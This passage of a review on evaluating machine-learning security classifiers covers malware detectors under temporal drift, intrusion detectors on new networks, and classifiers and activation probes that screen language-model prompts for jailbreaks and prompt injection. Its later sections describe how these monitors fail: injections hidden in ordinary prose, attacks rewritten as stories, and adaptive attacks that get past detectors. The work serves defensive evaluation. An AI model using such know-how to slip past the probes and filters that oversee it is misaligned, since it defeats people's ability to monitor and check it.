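A high share of malware in the test set also makes a useless detector look good. A detector that flags every app has a recall of 1. If 90% of the apps are malware, its precision is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.95, but if 10% are malware, its F1 is 0.18. MaMaDroid's original evaluation reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a setting where 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid with 90% malware, its F1 was 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 on later apps. The small drop suggests almost no decay, but 0.96 is barely better than the 0.95 from flagging every app. With 10% malware in both training and test sets, MaMaDroid's F1 fell from 0.83 in cross-validation to 0.32 on later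 apps.

The effect persists on newer apps. Chow and colleagues sampled Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 twice, each time with 19,645 malicious apps but a different number of benign ones. When malware made up 42% of the data, five detectors had average F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.61 on later apps. When it made up 10%, their scores were between 0.27 and 0.46. Both the training and test ratios changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the test ratio.

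Meeting C3 requires an estimate of the real ratio. For Android, the usual estimate of 10% dates from 2019. Chow and colleagues warn that it may no longer hold, but they use it because they have no better source. Evaluators who are unsure of the ratio can report recall and the false-positive rate, and calculate precision for several plausible ratios.

### Summarizing performance over time

A test on later data produces a score for each month, and comparing two detectors month by month is cumbersome. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced AUT (area under time), which summarizes the curve in one number between 0 and 1. For a performance measure P and N test periods,

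AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(X_k) + P(X_{k+1})] / 2, over k = 1, …, N − 1

where P(X_k) is the score in period k alone. The formula uses the trapezoid rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so

AUT(F1, 4 months) = (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70

The ordinary mean of these four scores is also 0.70, but AUT usually differs slightly from it because AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

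Very different detectors can have the same AUT:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| No change | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Late collapse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

An operator who retrains every two months should choose the detector whose performance collapses late, but an operator who can't retrain should probably choose the one whose performance stays stable.

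This problem led Kan and colleagues to withdraw one of their own conclusions. The 2019 study, which had two years of test data, found the neural network, DeepDrebin, more robust than the other detectors. Over four years, however, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.49 and Drebin 0.50. Year by year, Drebin's AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and DeepDrebin's was 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37, so DeepDrebin was better only in the second year. Kan and colleagues now recommend calculating AUT over windows of several lengths. In three-month windows, Drebin's AUT fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.14 at the end.

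AUT gives periods with few samples the same weight as periods with many, as do the yearly averages for LAMDA. Chow and colleagues evidently used the same dataset as Kan and colleagues, since the size, period and dating method match. It has only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving that month out raised one detector's average yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

A classifier may also score well on a single split by date through luck, because the training year happens to be informative or the following year brings little change. Chow and colleagues checked this by training on each year in turn and testing on the next. On the dataset just described, Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, which analyzes the network of calls inside an app, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. It was the worst of five detectors on the first two splits and the best on the last, so a researcher using only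 one split could have ranked it first or last depending on the year.

Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. Their remedy is A-AUT, the mean and standard deviation of AUT over all the splits. Drebin has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 for DeepDrebin. With only four splits, a difference of 0.02 in the mean is weak evidence that Drebin is better, but DeepDrebin's larger spread is a reason for caution. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) also rates detectors on their stability over time, along with the reliability of their confidence scores.

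### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues based their finding of milder drift in Windows and PDF malware on two case studies. For Windows, they used 255,499 benign and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018, taken from EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. They trained decision trees on the first three months and tested them on the other 21, obtaining an AUT of 0.80. F1 fell after January 2018 and then stabilized. Part of the fall occurred because EMBER's creators had deliberately included more evasive malware in the 2018 data. But a program counted as malicious only if at least 40 scanners flagged it, which probably made the malware easier to detect.

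The PDF data came from 14 weeks in 2012 and contained about 1.5 million benign and 102,000 malicious files. A model trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 on the next ten. Kan and colleagues suggest either that the features were robust, since many PDF attacks need embedded JavaScript, or that ten weeks were too few for drift to show. The test can't show which explanation is right. Neither case study could check C3 properly, because there is no good estimate of how common malware is among Windows programs or PDF files in use.

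Newer Windows results also show modest decay. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested several detectors on programs first seen between June 2023 and December 2024, split by date into four equal groups. The F1 of a detector based on EMBER fell from 0.948 in the oldest group to 0.905 in the newest. The paper's own detector, which uses a language model and looks up known programs with similar code, had a smaller drop in F1, from 0.968 to 0.951. The EMBER-based detector's drop of 0.04 in about 18 months is far smaller than Drebin's, but the two tests differ in platform, period, labels and class ratio.

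### How far retraining and tuning help

Tests on later data can also show how often an operator needs to update a classifier. Kan and colleagues compared several schedules on their Android data. In the most demanding one, they added every new app, correctly labeled, to the training data each month. In the less demanding ones, they used active learning, which requests labels only for the apps the model is least certain about. The table gives AUT for F1 over 48 months.

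| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels in total | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 1% of labels gives almost half the gain of full labelling. Even with every label, both detectors score slightly below their cross-validation results of 0.85 and 0.84. Cross-validation is therefore a reasonable estimate of the best case, in which the training data are always complete and up to date.

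Operators are unlikely to reach that best case. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day enter the Google Play store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. Labelling 1% of that stream would take 100 reviews a day, more than such a company can manage. The experiment also gave the models labels sooner than an operator could have had them, although it did not train them on future apps. Kan and colleagues trusted their labels because VirusTotal verdicts settle after about a year, but the retrained models received these settled verdicts within a month.

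*CITADEL* (2025) criticizes methods for adapting to drift because many assume a constant supply of labels and their developers test them over short periods. It combines a small number of labels with unlabelled data instead. Another option is to reject uncertain verdicts.

Tuning requires no new labels. A model trained on more malware moves its decision boundary towards the goodware, so it catches more malware and raises more false alarms. Kan and colleagues proposed a procedure that finds a good training ratio without looking at the test data:

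1. Set aside the last months of the training period as a validation set with a realistic share of malware.
2. Remove goodware from the remaining training data until malware makes up a chosen share, keeping the goodware about which the model is least certain.
3. Train the model and calculate its AUT on the validation set.
4. Repeat with other shares, and keep the one with the highest AUT whose error rate stays below a fixed limit.

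The procedure set the malware share at 55% for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin to maximize F1. This raised AUT over four years only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.53 for DeepDrebin. Drebin missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, which many operators would consider a bad tradeoff. DeepDrebin missed 1,671 fewer malicious apps and raised 1,670 more false alarms.

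Tuning helped somewhat more over the first two years, when Drebin's AUT rose from 0.61 to 0.64 and DeepDrebin's from 0.64 to 0.68. It also raised AUT from 0.80 to 0.83 on the Windows data and from 0.97 to 0.98 on the PDF data. The best ratio changes over time. When Kan and colleagues repeated the procedure on apps from 2015 and from 2016, they got 35% malware for both detectors each time. New labels produced much larger gains than tuning did.

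### How common were these errors?

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences, for ten common errors in the use of machine learning. The papers covered topics such as malware detection, intrusion detection and finding software vulnerabilities. Two reviewers read each paper independently, discussed disagreements with a third, and chose the milder rating when in doubt.

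Every paper had at least three of the ten errors. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping in 73%. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) reports that these errors were fully present in 60% and 57% of the papers, respectively. In 47% of the papers, the researchers tested a system only in the laboratory and didn't discuss its practical limits. Across all the papers, the researchers discussed only 22% of their errors.

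These categories are broader than temporal and spatial bias. Data snooping includes tuning on the test set, for instance, so 73% is not the share of papers with a random split. The reviewers also picked the papers as representative examples instead of drawing them at random. Still, when Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the errors. 44% had no opinion on whether data snooping is easy to avoid.

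### Has practice improved?

Testing on later data has become much more common since 2019, at least for Android malware. In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues counted 415 citations of the original study by September 2024. Among the citing papers, 34 removed temporal bias from their tests, 17 removed spatial bias and 27 removed both. Only ten used AUT. TESSERACT's own developers made the count, and it covers only papers that cite the study, so it doesn't measure what share of the field follows the method.

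Researchers also have better data for such tests in LAMDA and *McNdroid* (2026). *McNdroid* provides several kinds of features for Android apps spanning 12 years. In its evaluation, changes in malware still reduced detection over long periods and caused difficulties for methods designed to adapt.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, from November 2026, has one of the most careful recent designs. It orders Windows programs by the week they were first submitted to VirusTotal, draws malware and goodware from the same weeks, never tunes on test weeks, and removes exact duplicates shared by the training and test data. It also runs the same models on a random split to measure how much that inflates the results. The test data contain 50% malware, which violates C3, so the plan includes a second analysis at a realistic ratio. The researchers fixed this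 analysis before testing, which prevents them from choosing the better-looking ratio afterwards.

Other recent work still relies on random splits. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, randomly divides its main collection of 749,986 files into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. It adds an analysis over time with other data. VirusTotal had only a third of those programs and a first-seen date for 7% of that third, so the analysis uses the timestamp inside each program, which a malware author can set to any value. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* calls random splits a recurring weakness in research on industrial systems.

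Even for Android, most datasets fall short of the newest recommendations. Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets. Researchers had evaluated only seven of them on more than one split by date, and had ignored the differences between kinds of date for 33. Many of the datasets are older than the recommendations, so these counts mainly show how much work remains and are weaker evidence that the researchers were careless.

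Language models have introduced a new form of leakage, which Saul and colleagues had to consider when they tested Gemini on old malware. C1 has to hold for everything a model has learned from, including the web text used in its initial training, which developers often don't disclose. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that use language models for security or study the models' own security. Data leakage was present or likely in 65% of them. In more than half of these cases, it was only likely, because nobody could check the training data. To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of models that look for vulnerabilities in code, and F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

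The 65% isn't directly comparable to the 73% that Arp and colleagues found for data snooping, because the surveys cover different topics and use different definitions. Together, the surveys suggest that leakage remained common after the first warnings, partly because it took new forms.

A classifier built on a hosted language model can also change while the attacks stay the same. Evertz and colleagues ran one hate speech detection method on the same posts with three versions of GPT-4. Recall was 82% with the June 2023 version and 41% with the January 2024 version. An evaluator who tests such a classifier on later data has to keep the model version fixed, or a change in the model will look like drift in the data.

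## Does a good result on one source of data hold for another?

When a classifier is tested on later data, the training and test examples usually still come from one collection. The same researchers gathered both from the same places and labelled them by the same rule, and a classifier can learn patterns that come from those choices. Evaluators can detect this with a held-out-source test, in which they test the classifier on a whole dataset, or on all the data from one site, that they kept out of training.

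### Two Android datasets from the same years

Chow and colleagues compared two well-known collections of Android apps, API Graph and Transcendent, for the years 2014 to 2018. Both meet TESSERACT's constraints on dates and class ratio. They trained five detectors on each year's apps and tested them on the next year's. The table gives the mean AUT for F1. RAMDA and HCC are neural networks, and HCC also learns from the names of malware families.

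| Detector | API Graph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Every detector scored 0.16 to 0.21 higher on API Graph. Within either dataset, the means for Drebin, DeepDrebin and HCC lie no more than 0.04 apart. A researcher who compared a new method's score on API Graph with an older method's published score on Transcendent could therefore mistake a difference between datasets for progress. (The two versions of the study give means for Transcendent that differ by about 0.02.)

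Chow and colleagues examined five factors that the constraints don't cover: temporal luck, date type, dataset size, labelling threshold and app markets. Temporal luck can't explain a gap that remains after averaging over four years.

The type of date used to order apps affects results, but it probably doesn't explain this gap. Transcendent uses the date an app's code file was last changed and API Graph uses the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal, and the two are usually close together. The team also reordered Transcendent by the date AndroZoo downloaded each app, which for Google Play is typically within five days of release. When they trained on 2016 and tested on 2017 and 2018, all five detectors decayed more than with the original dates. Ordering apps by creation date can therefore make a test too easy as well as too hard.

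Both datasets are also small, which makes monthly scores noisy on both but doesn't favour either. Estimating a proportion to within 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 6,500 apps a month, of which 650 should be malware. API Graph averages 373 malicious apps a month and Transcendent averages 439.

Chow and colleagues drew new samples using API Graph's labelling threshold of fifteen scanners and the lower threshold of four. The mix of old and new malware families barely differed between them, although the stricter threshold had looked like a more promising explanation. The stricter threshold mainly changed where the malware came from, and it kept only 14% of the malware in AndroZoo, compared with 44% for the lower one.

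The evidence is strongest for the app markets. Nearly all of API Graph's goodware was available on Google Play, but only 10% of its malware was, and 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a repository for malware samples. In Transcendent, 95% of the goodware and 49% of the malware were on Google Play. To measure the effect of such an imbalance, the team collected new apps from Google Play and other markets. They trained on 20,000 apps and tested on 5,000, splitting them at random instead of by date. The table gives the F1 scores.

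| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Half from each | Google Play | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Half from each | Other markets | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.90 | 0.94 |
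| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Opposite arrangement | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last two rows show the detectors using a shortcut. Both scored highest when each class came from its own market, because they could tell the markets apart instead of recognizing malware. When the team swapped the markets in the test data, F1 fell to 0.08, below the 0.18 from flagging every app.

The API Graph dataset resembles the arrangement that inflated scores, in which malware and goodware came from different markets, and this is the most likely reason for its high results. Chow and colleagues did not rebuild the dataset with matching markets, so they don't know how much of the gap this explains. They recommend taking malware and goodware from the same markets and reporting results for each market separately. Training on a mixture helped a great deal in this experiment. A detector trained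 on half the apps from each group did about as well on each group as a detector trained for that group alone.

### Intrusion detectors on a second network

Datasets of network attacks carry a similar risk, because researchers usually stage the attacks in a laboratory with a small set of tools. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) tested detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, two collections of staged traffic in which each example summarizes one connection. The two networks differ in layout, but the attacks come largely from the same tools.

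A random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, had an F1 of 0.997 on a random split of the 2017 data. A single attack, such as repeated password guessing, produces thousands of nearly identical connections, so the random split put near-copies of training connections in the test set. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns, or days where the data did not identify campaigns, the best F1 of any model fell to 0.60.

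Part of that fall came from faults in the data. On a version of the 2017 traffic with corrected labels and connection records, the same kind of test gave an F1 of up to 0.95. Campos kept only successful attacks in that version, which may have made the task easier. These methods therefore probably generalize to new campaigns better than the 0.60 suggests, though not as well as the 0.997 suggests.

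Campos also trained on one year's dataset and tested on the other's. F1 is a poor measure here because it depends on the share of attacks in the data, which is about 20% for 2017 and about 58% for 2018, where Campos removed most of the harmless traffic. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic let through. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the held-out campaigns, the figures are the best of four settings.

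| Test data | Training data | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Other 2017 campaigns | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 2018 | Other 2018 campaigns | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The random forest performed worse on new campaigns, but moving to the other network caused almost no further loss. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, lost more. When trained on 2017 data, it detected only 24% of the 2018 attacks. Two methods can thus both score near-perfectly on a random split but differ greatly in how well they transfer.

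These two datasets are closely related, so this is a mild test. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) used a less similar pair, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. A random forest reached accuracies of 95.08% and 99.79% when trained and tested on the same dataset, but accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that such failures recur in network intrusion detection.

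Campos noticed that a model recognized many cross-site scripting attacks in the 2018 data from connection summaries alone. In these attacks, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, but the summaries leave out the page's content, where the evidence is. Campos suspects that the model learned the timing or size of the packets that the attack tool happened to send. If so, it would miss the same attack from a different tool.

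### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single held-out dataset may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation therefore repeats the test with every dataset in turn. For datasets D_1 to D_K,

LODO_i = performance on D_i of a classifier trained on all the other datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied LODO to filters for malicious prompts. Some of these prompts ask for harmful content outright. Others are jailbreaks, which use role play or clever wording to get around a language model's safety training. Still others are prompt injections, which hide an attacker's instructions in text the model processes, such as an email. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly alike, which left 17 rounds of testing.

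The classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's activations as features. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 of them for every word fragment. Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression, which weights each activation and adds up the results, much as Drebin does with its strings.

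| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures imply 16.9 for the smallest model. For Llama, the chance that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC was still 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, because those test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

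Results for single datasets varied far more than the averages. The probe for Llama classified 97% of the SafeGuard prompts correctly but caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive in the output of a software tool, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. An operator therefore can't use an average like 0.912 to predict how well a probe will perform on the next source of prompts.

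The composition of the benchmark makes shortcuts easy. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. The source is easy to identify, since a classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both classes.

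Some of the drop in AUC may also come from differences in score scale. LODO trains a separate classifier in each round, and the overall AUC compares scores from all 17 classifiers as if they shared one scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so the scales don't quite match. A classifier can also rank examples poorly within a single source. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, AUC was only 0.655.

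Leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack from the training data. Only Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it consist of attempts to extract a password, so a classifier tested on them has had little chance to learn about such attempts. LODO then measures the effect of a new source and a new kind of attack together. Fomin checked this by holding out entire categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when the training data contained no other dataset of harmful requests, but accuracy on injections hidden in other text hardly changed, going from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on similar attacks from another source evidently helps in only some categories.

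### Which features depend on one dataset?

LODO produces a set of weights in every round, and Fomin used them to look for features whose importance rests on a single dataset. Raw activations are hard to interpret, so he first passed them through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each number ideally stands for one concept. He then trained a probe on these features. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the datasets in training, and w_j(−i) its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

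r_j = min_i w_j(−i) / w_j

An invented example with three datasets and two features shows how it works.

| | Prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions | Prompt has the layout of an email |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight without dataset A | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Weight without dataset B | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight without dataset C | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Retention | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 | 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 |

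The instruction feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The email feature loses most of its weight when dataset B is left out, which might be a collection of attacks sent by email. A negative retention would mean that a feature now indicates the opposite class.

Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell below this cut-off for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

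Six of Llama's 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so an evaluator who checked only whether each feature was more common in attacks would have accepted all six. But one of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but it does not prove that the feature is spurious. If only one source contains attempts to extract a password, a good sign of such attempts will lose its weight when that source is left out. Fomin traces six of the shortcut features to Mosscap, so this may well have happened. Someone still has to look at each feature to find out why its weight depends on one dataset.

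Fomin also used retention to adjust explanations. Explanations of a probe's prediction usually list the features with the largest contributions z_j × w_j, where z_j is how strongly feature j is active in the prompt. Fomin multiplied each contribution by the feature's retention, ranking features by z_j × w_j × r_j. Suppose the instruction feature has an activation of 1 and the email feature an activation of 2. Their ordinary contributions are 2.0 and 3.0, so the email feature ranks first. After the adjustment they are 1.8 and 0.6, so the instruction feature ranks first.

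In a trial with 1,000 prompts, the adjustment changed the top 20 features for 98.1%. Features that dropped out of the top 20 had an average retention of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for those that replaced them. The formula makes such a result almost certain, and nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful. The adjusted list no longer describes how the probe reached its score. If an email layout triggered the alarm, a person checking the classifier needs to know that, so it would be safer to show both lists.

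### Why the gap is hard to close

If the 14 features caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin removed them and retrained, and the mean AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. The AUC on individual datasets rose or fell by up to 2.8 points. Other features evidently carried much the same information. The result rules out these 14 features as the sole cause of the gap. The probe may still rely on the source of a prompt, because traces of the source are spread over many more features.

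He then tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to make the dataset unrecognizable to a second model | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight, by the inverse square root of size | −0.5 |
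| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these attempts came close to restoring the lost performance. The attempt to remove 16 directions is the most informative, because it directly targeted information about the source and made performance worse overall. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a collection of email attacks, but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points). The directions that identify a dataset must therefore also help to detect attacks.

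This makes sense if datasets differ in the attacks they contain as well as in their formatting, because removing information about a prompt's source would then also remove some information about the attack. Fomin considers this overlap consistent with the evidence but not a proven cause. He tuned the remedies only moderately, so a better-tuned version of one might still work. For now, adding sources to the training data looks more promising than removing source-specific information. Adding sources worked for Android markets, but the test apps came from markets already included in the training data.

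### Short prompts and very long ones

New data can differ from the training data simply in length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, because prompts of up to a million tokens (word fragments) produce too many activations to fit in the chips' memory. They then tested the probes on attack requests hidden among whole code repositories.

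The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt, so it can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100) / 200 = 2, which indicates an attack. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same request gives an average of (500 − 999,900) / 1,000,000, or about −1.

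Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because any one of a million harmless tokens could get a stray high score. The team's preferred design averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the probe has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest window average. This average stays high for a harmful request, which produces a run of high scores, but a single stray score is diluted by the lower scores around it.

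| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
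| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first two probes look only slightly worse than the others on short attacks, so a test on short prompts would have given no reason to reject them. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The window design achieved nearly the same result without long training prompts.

It did not help with attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The probe that used the highest token scores caught most of these, but it flagged so many harmless prompts that it would be useless in practice. No classifier was best on every kind of test data, which is a reason to test for each expected change separately.

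Two other techniques improved the results further. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The team also let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google used the findings for probes that now monitor Gemini.

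### When the threshold does not carry over

A fixed threshold can fail on a new source even if the classifier still ranks attacks above harmless inputs, as happened over time on API Graph. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built the Iris Cyber Probe for the company Reflection AI, to run on its language model Beam. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from long sessions in which a model worked as an agent.

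The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. On the main test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The test sessions came from the same sources as the training data, so this comparison does not test either on a new source. Separate results for each source show how much the fixed threshold's effect varied. These figures are for whole sessions, except for CyberSecEval, where they are for single requests.

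| Source | Used in training | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | Yes | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | Yes | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake (vendor) | Yes | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | Yes | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| CyberSecEval (security questions) | No | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| SWE-chat (ordinary coding) | No | – | 0.6% |

False alarm rates ranged from 0.6% to 19.3% across sources, though the highest figure comes from few sessions and has a standard error of 8.6 points. The sources also differ in how closely their harmless cases resemble attacks, so a low rate on ordinary coding is expected. Still, an operator who expected 5% everywhere would be wrong most of the time. Detection also declined as the preceding text got longer. Alfano and colleagues caution that the content of long sessions differed too, and that only 29 sessions had more than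 128,000 tokens before the passage in question.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three public detectors of prompt injection: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each detector gives a text a score *p* between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability of an attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same threshold on all other data. The table gives the share of attacks missed.

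| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, large | Prompt-Guard-2, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, same dataset | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hidden instructions that change the task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The paper's main measure is severity, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity had to be at least 0.97 whatever the detectors did. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to measure, which Biswas takes to mean that the detectors miss attacks with near-certainty. The miss rates in the table are better evidence of the problem, because they show that many attacks scored below 0.03.

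Biswas makes a sounder point about calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match actual frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. On hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a respectable average calibration error of 0.062, but its scores for the attacks alone were on average 0.907 below the correct score of 1.

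These two figures are compatible because the test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document a score of 60/838, or 0.07, would be perfectly calibrated by the usual measure but useless for finding attacks. The 0.907 therefore shows that an operator should not accept a low calibration error as evidence that a low score means safety, though it does not prove poor calibration in the ordinary sense.

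Some of the misses come from the text around the attack. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded injected instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length was not the reason, since the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instructions but 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding. Ordinary prose seems to lower the detector's score, and attackers hide real injections in ordinary prose.

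A new threshold can fix some failures of this kind. Biswas also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. It missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that change the task, but its AUC on them was 0.91, so a lower threshold would have caught many more with a tolerable number of false alarms. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the same attacks, worse than guessing, so no threshold could help. Results from a held-out-source test should therefore include both the AUC within the new source and the errors at the old threshold.

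### Attackers who adapt

A LODO test doesn't include attacks written to defeat the classifier being tested. Fomin states that a small gap between cross-validation and LODO results does not imply resistance to an attacker who adapts. A classifier could do well on every held-out dataset and still have a weakness that a few hundred attempts would expose. Fomin cites 2025 research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

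Biswas tested detectors against a fairly weak attacker, a program that rewrote injections as innocuous prose with no access to the detectors' internals. The detectors missed close to 100% of the rewritten injections, some of which still worked against a language model. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their improved probes did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

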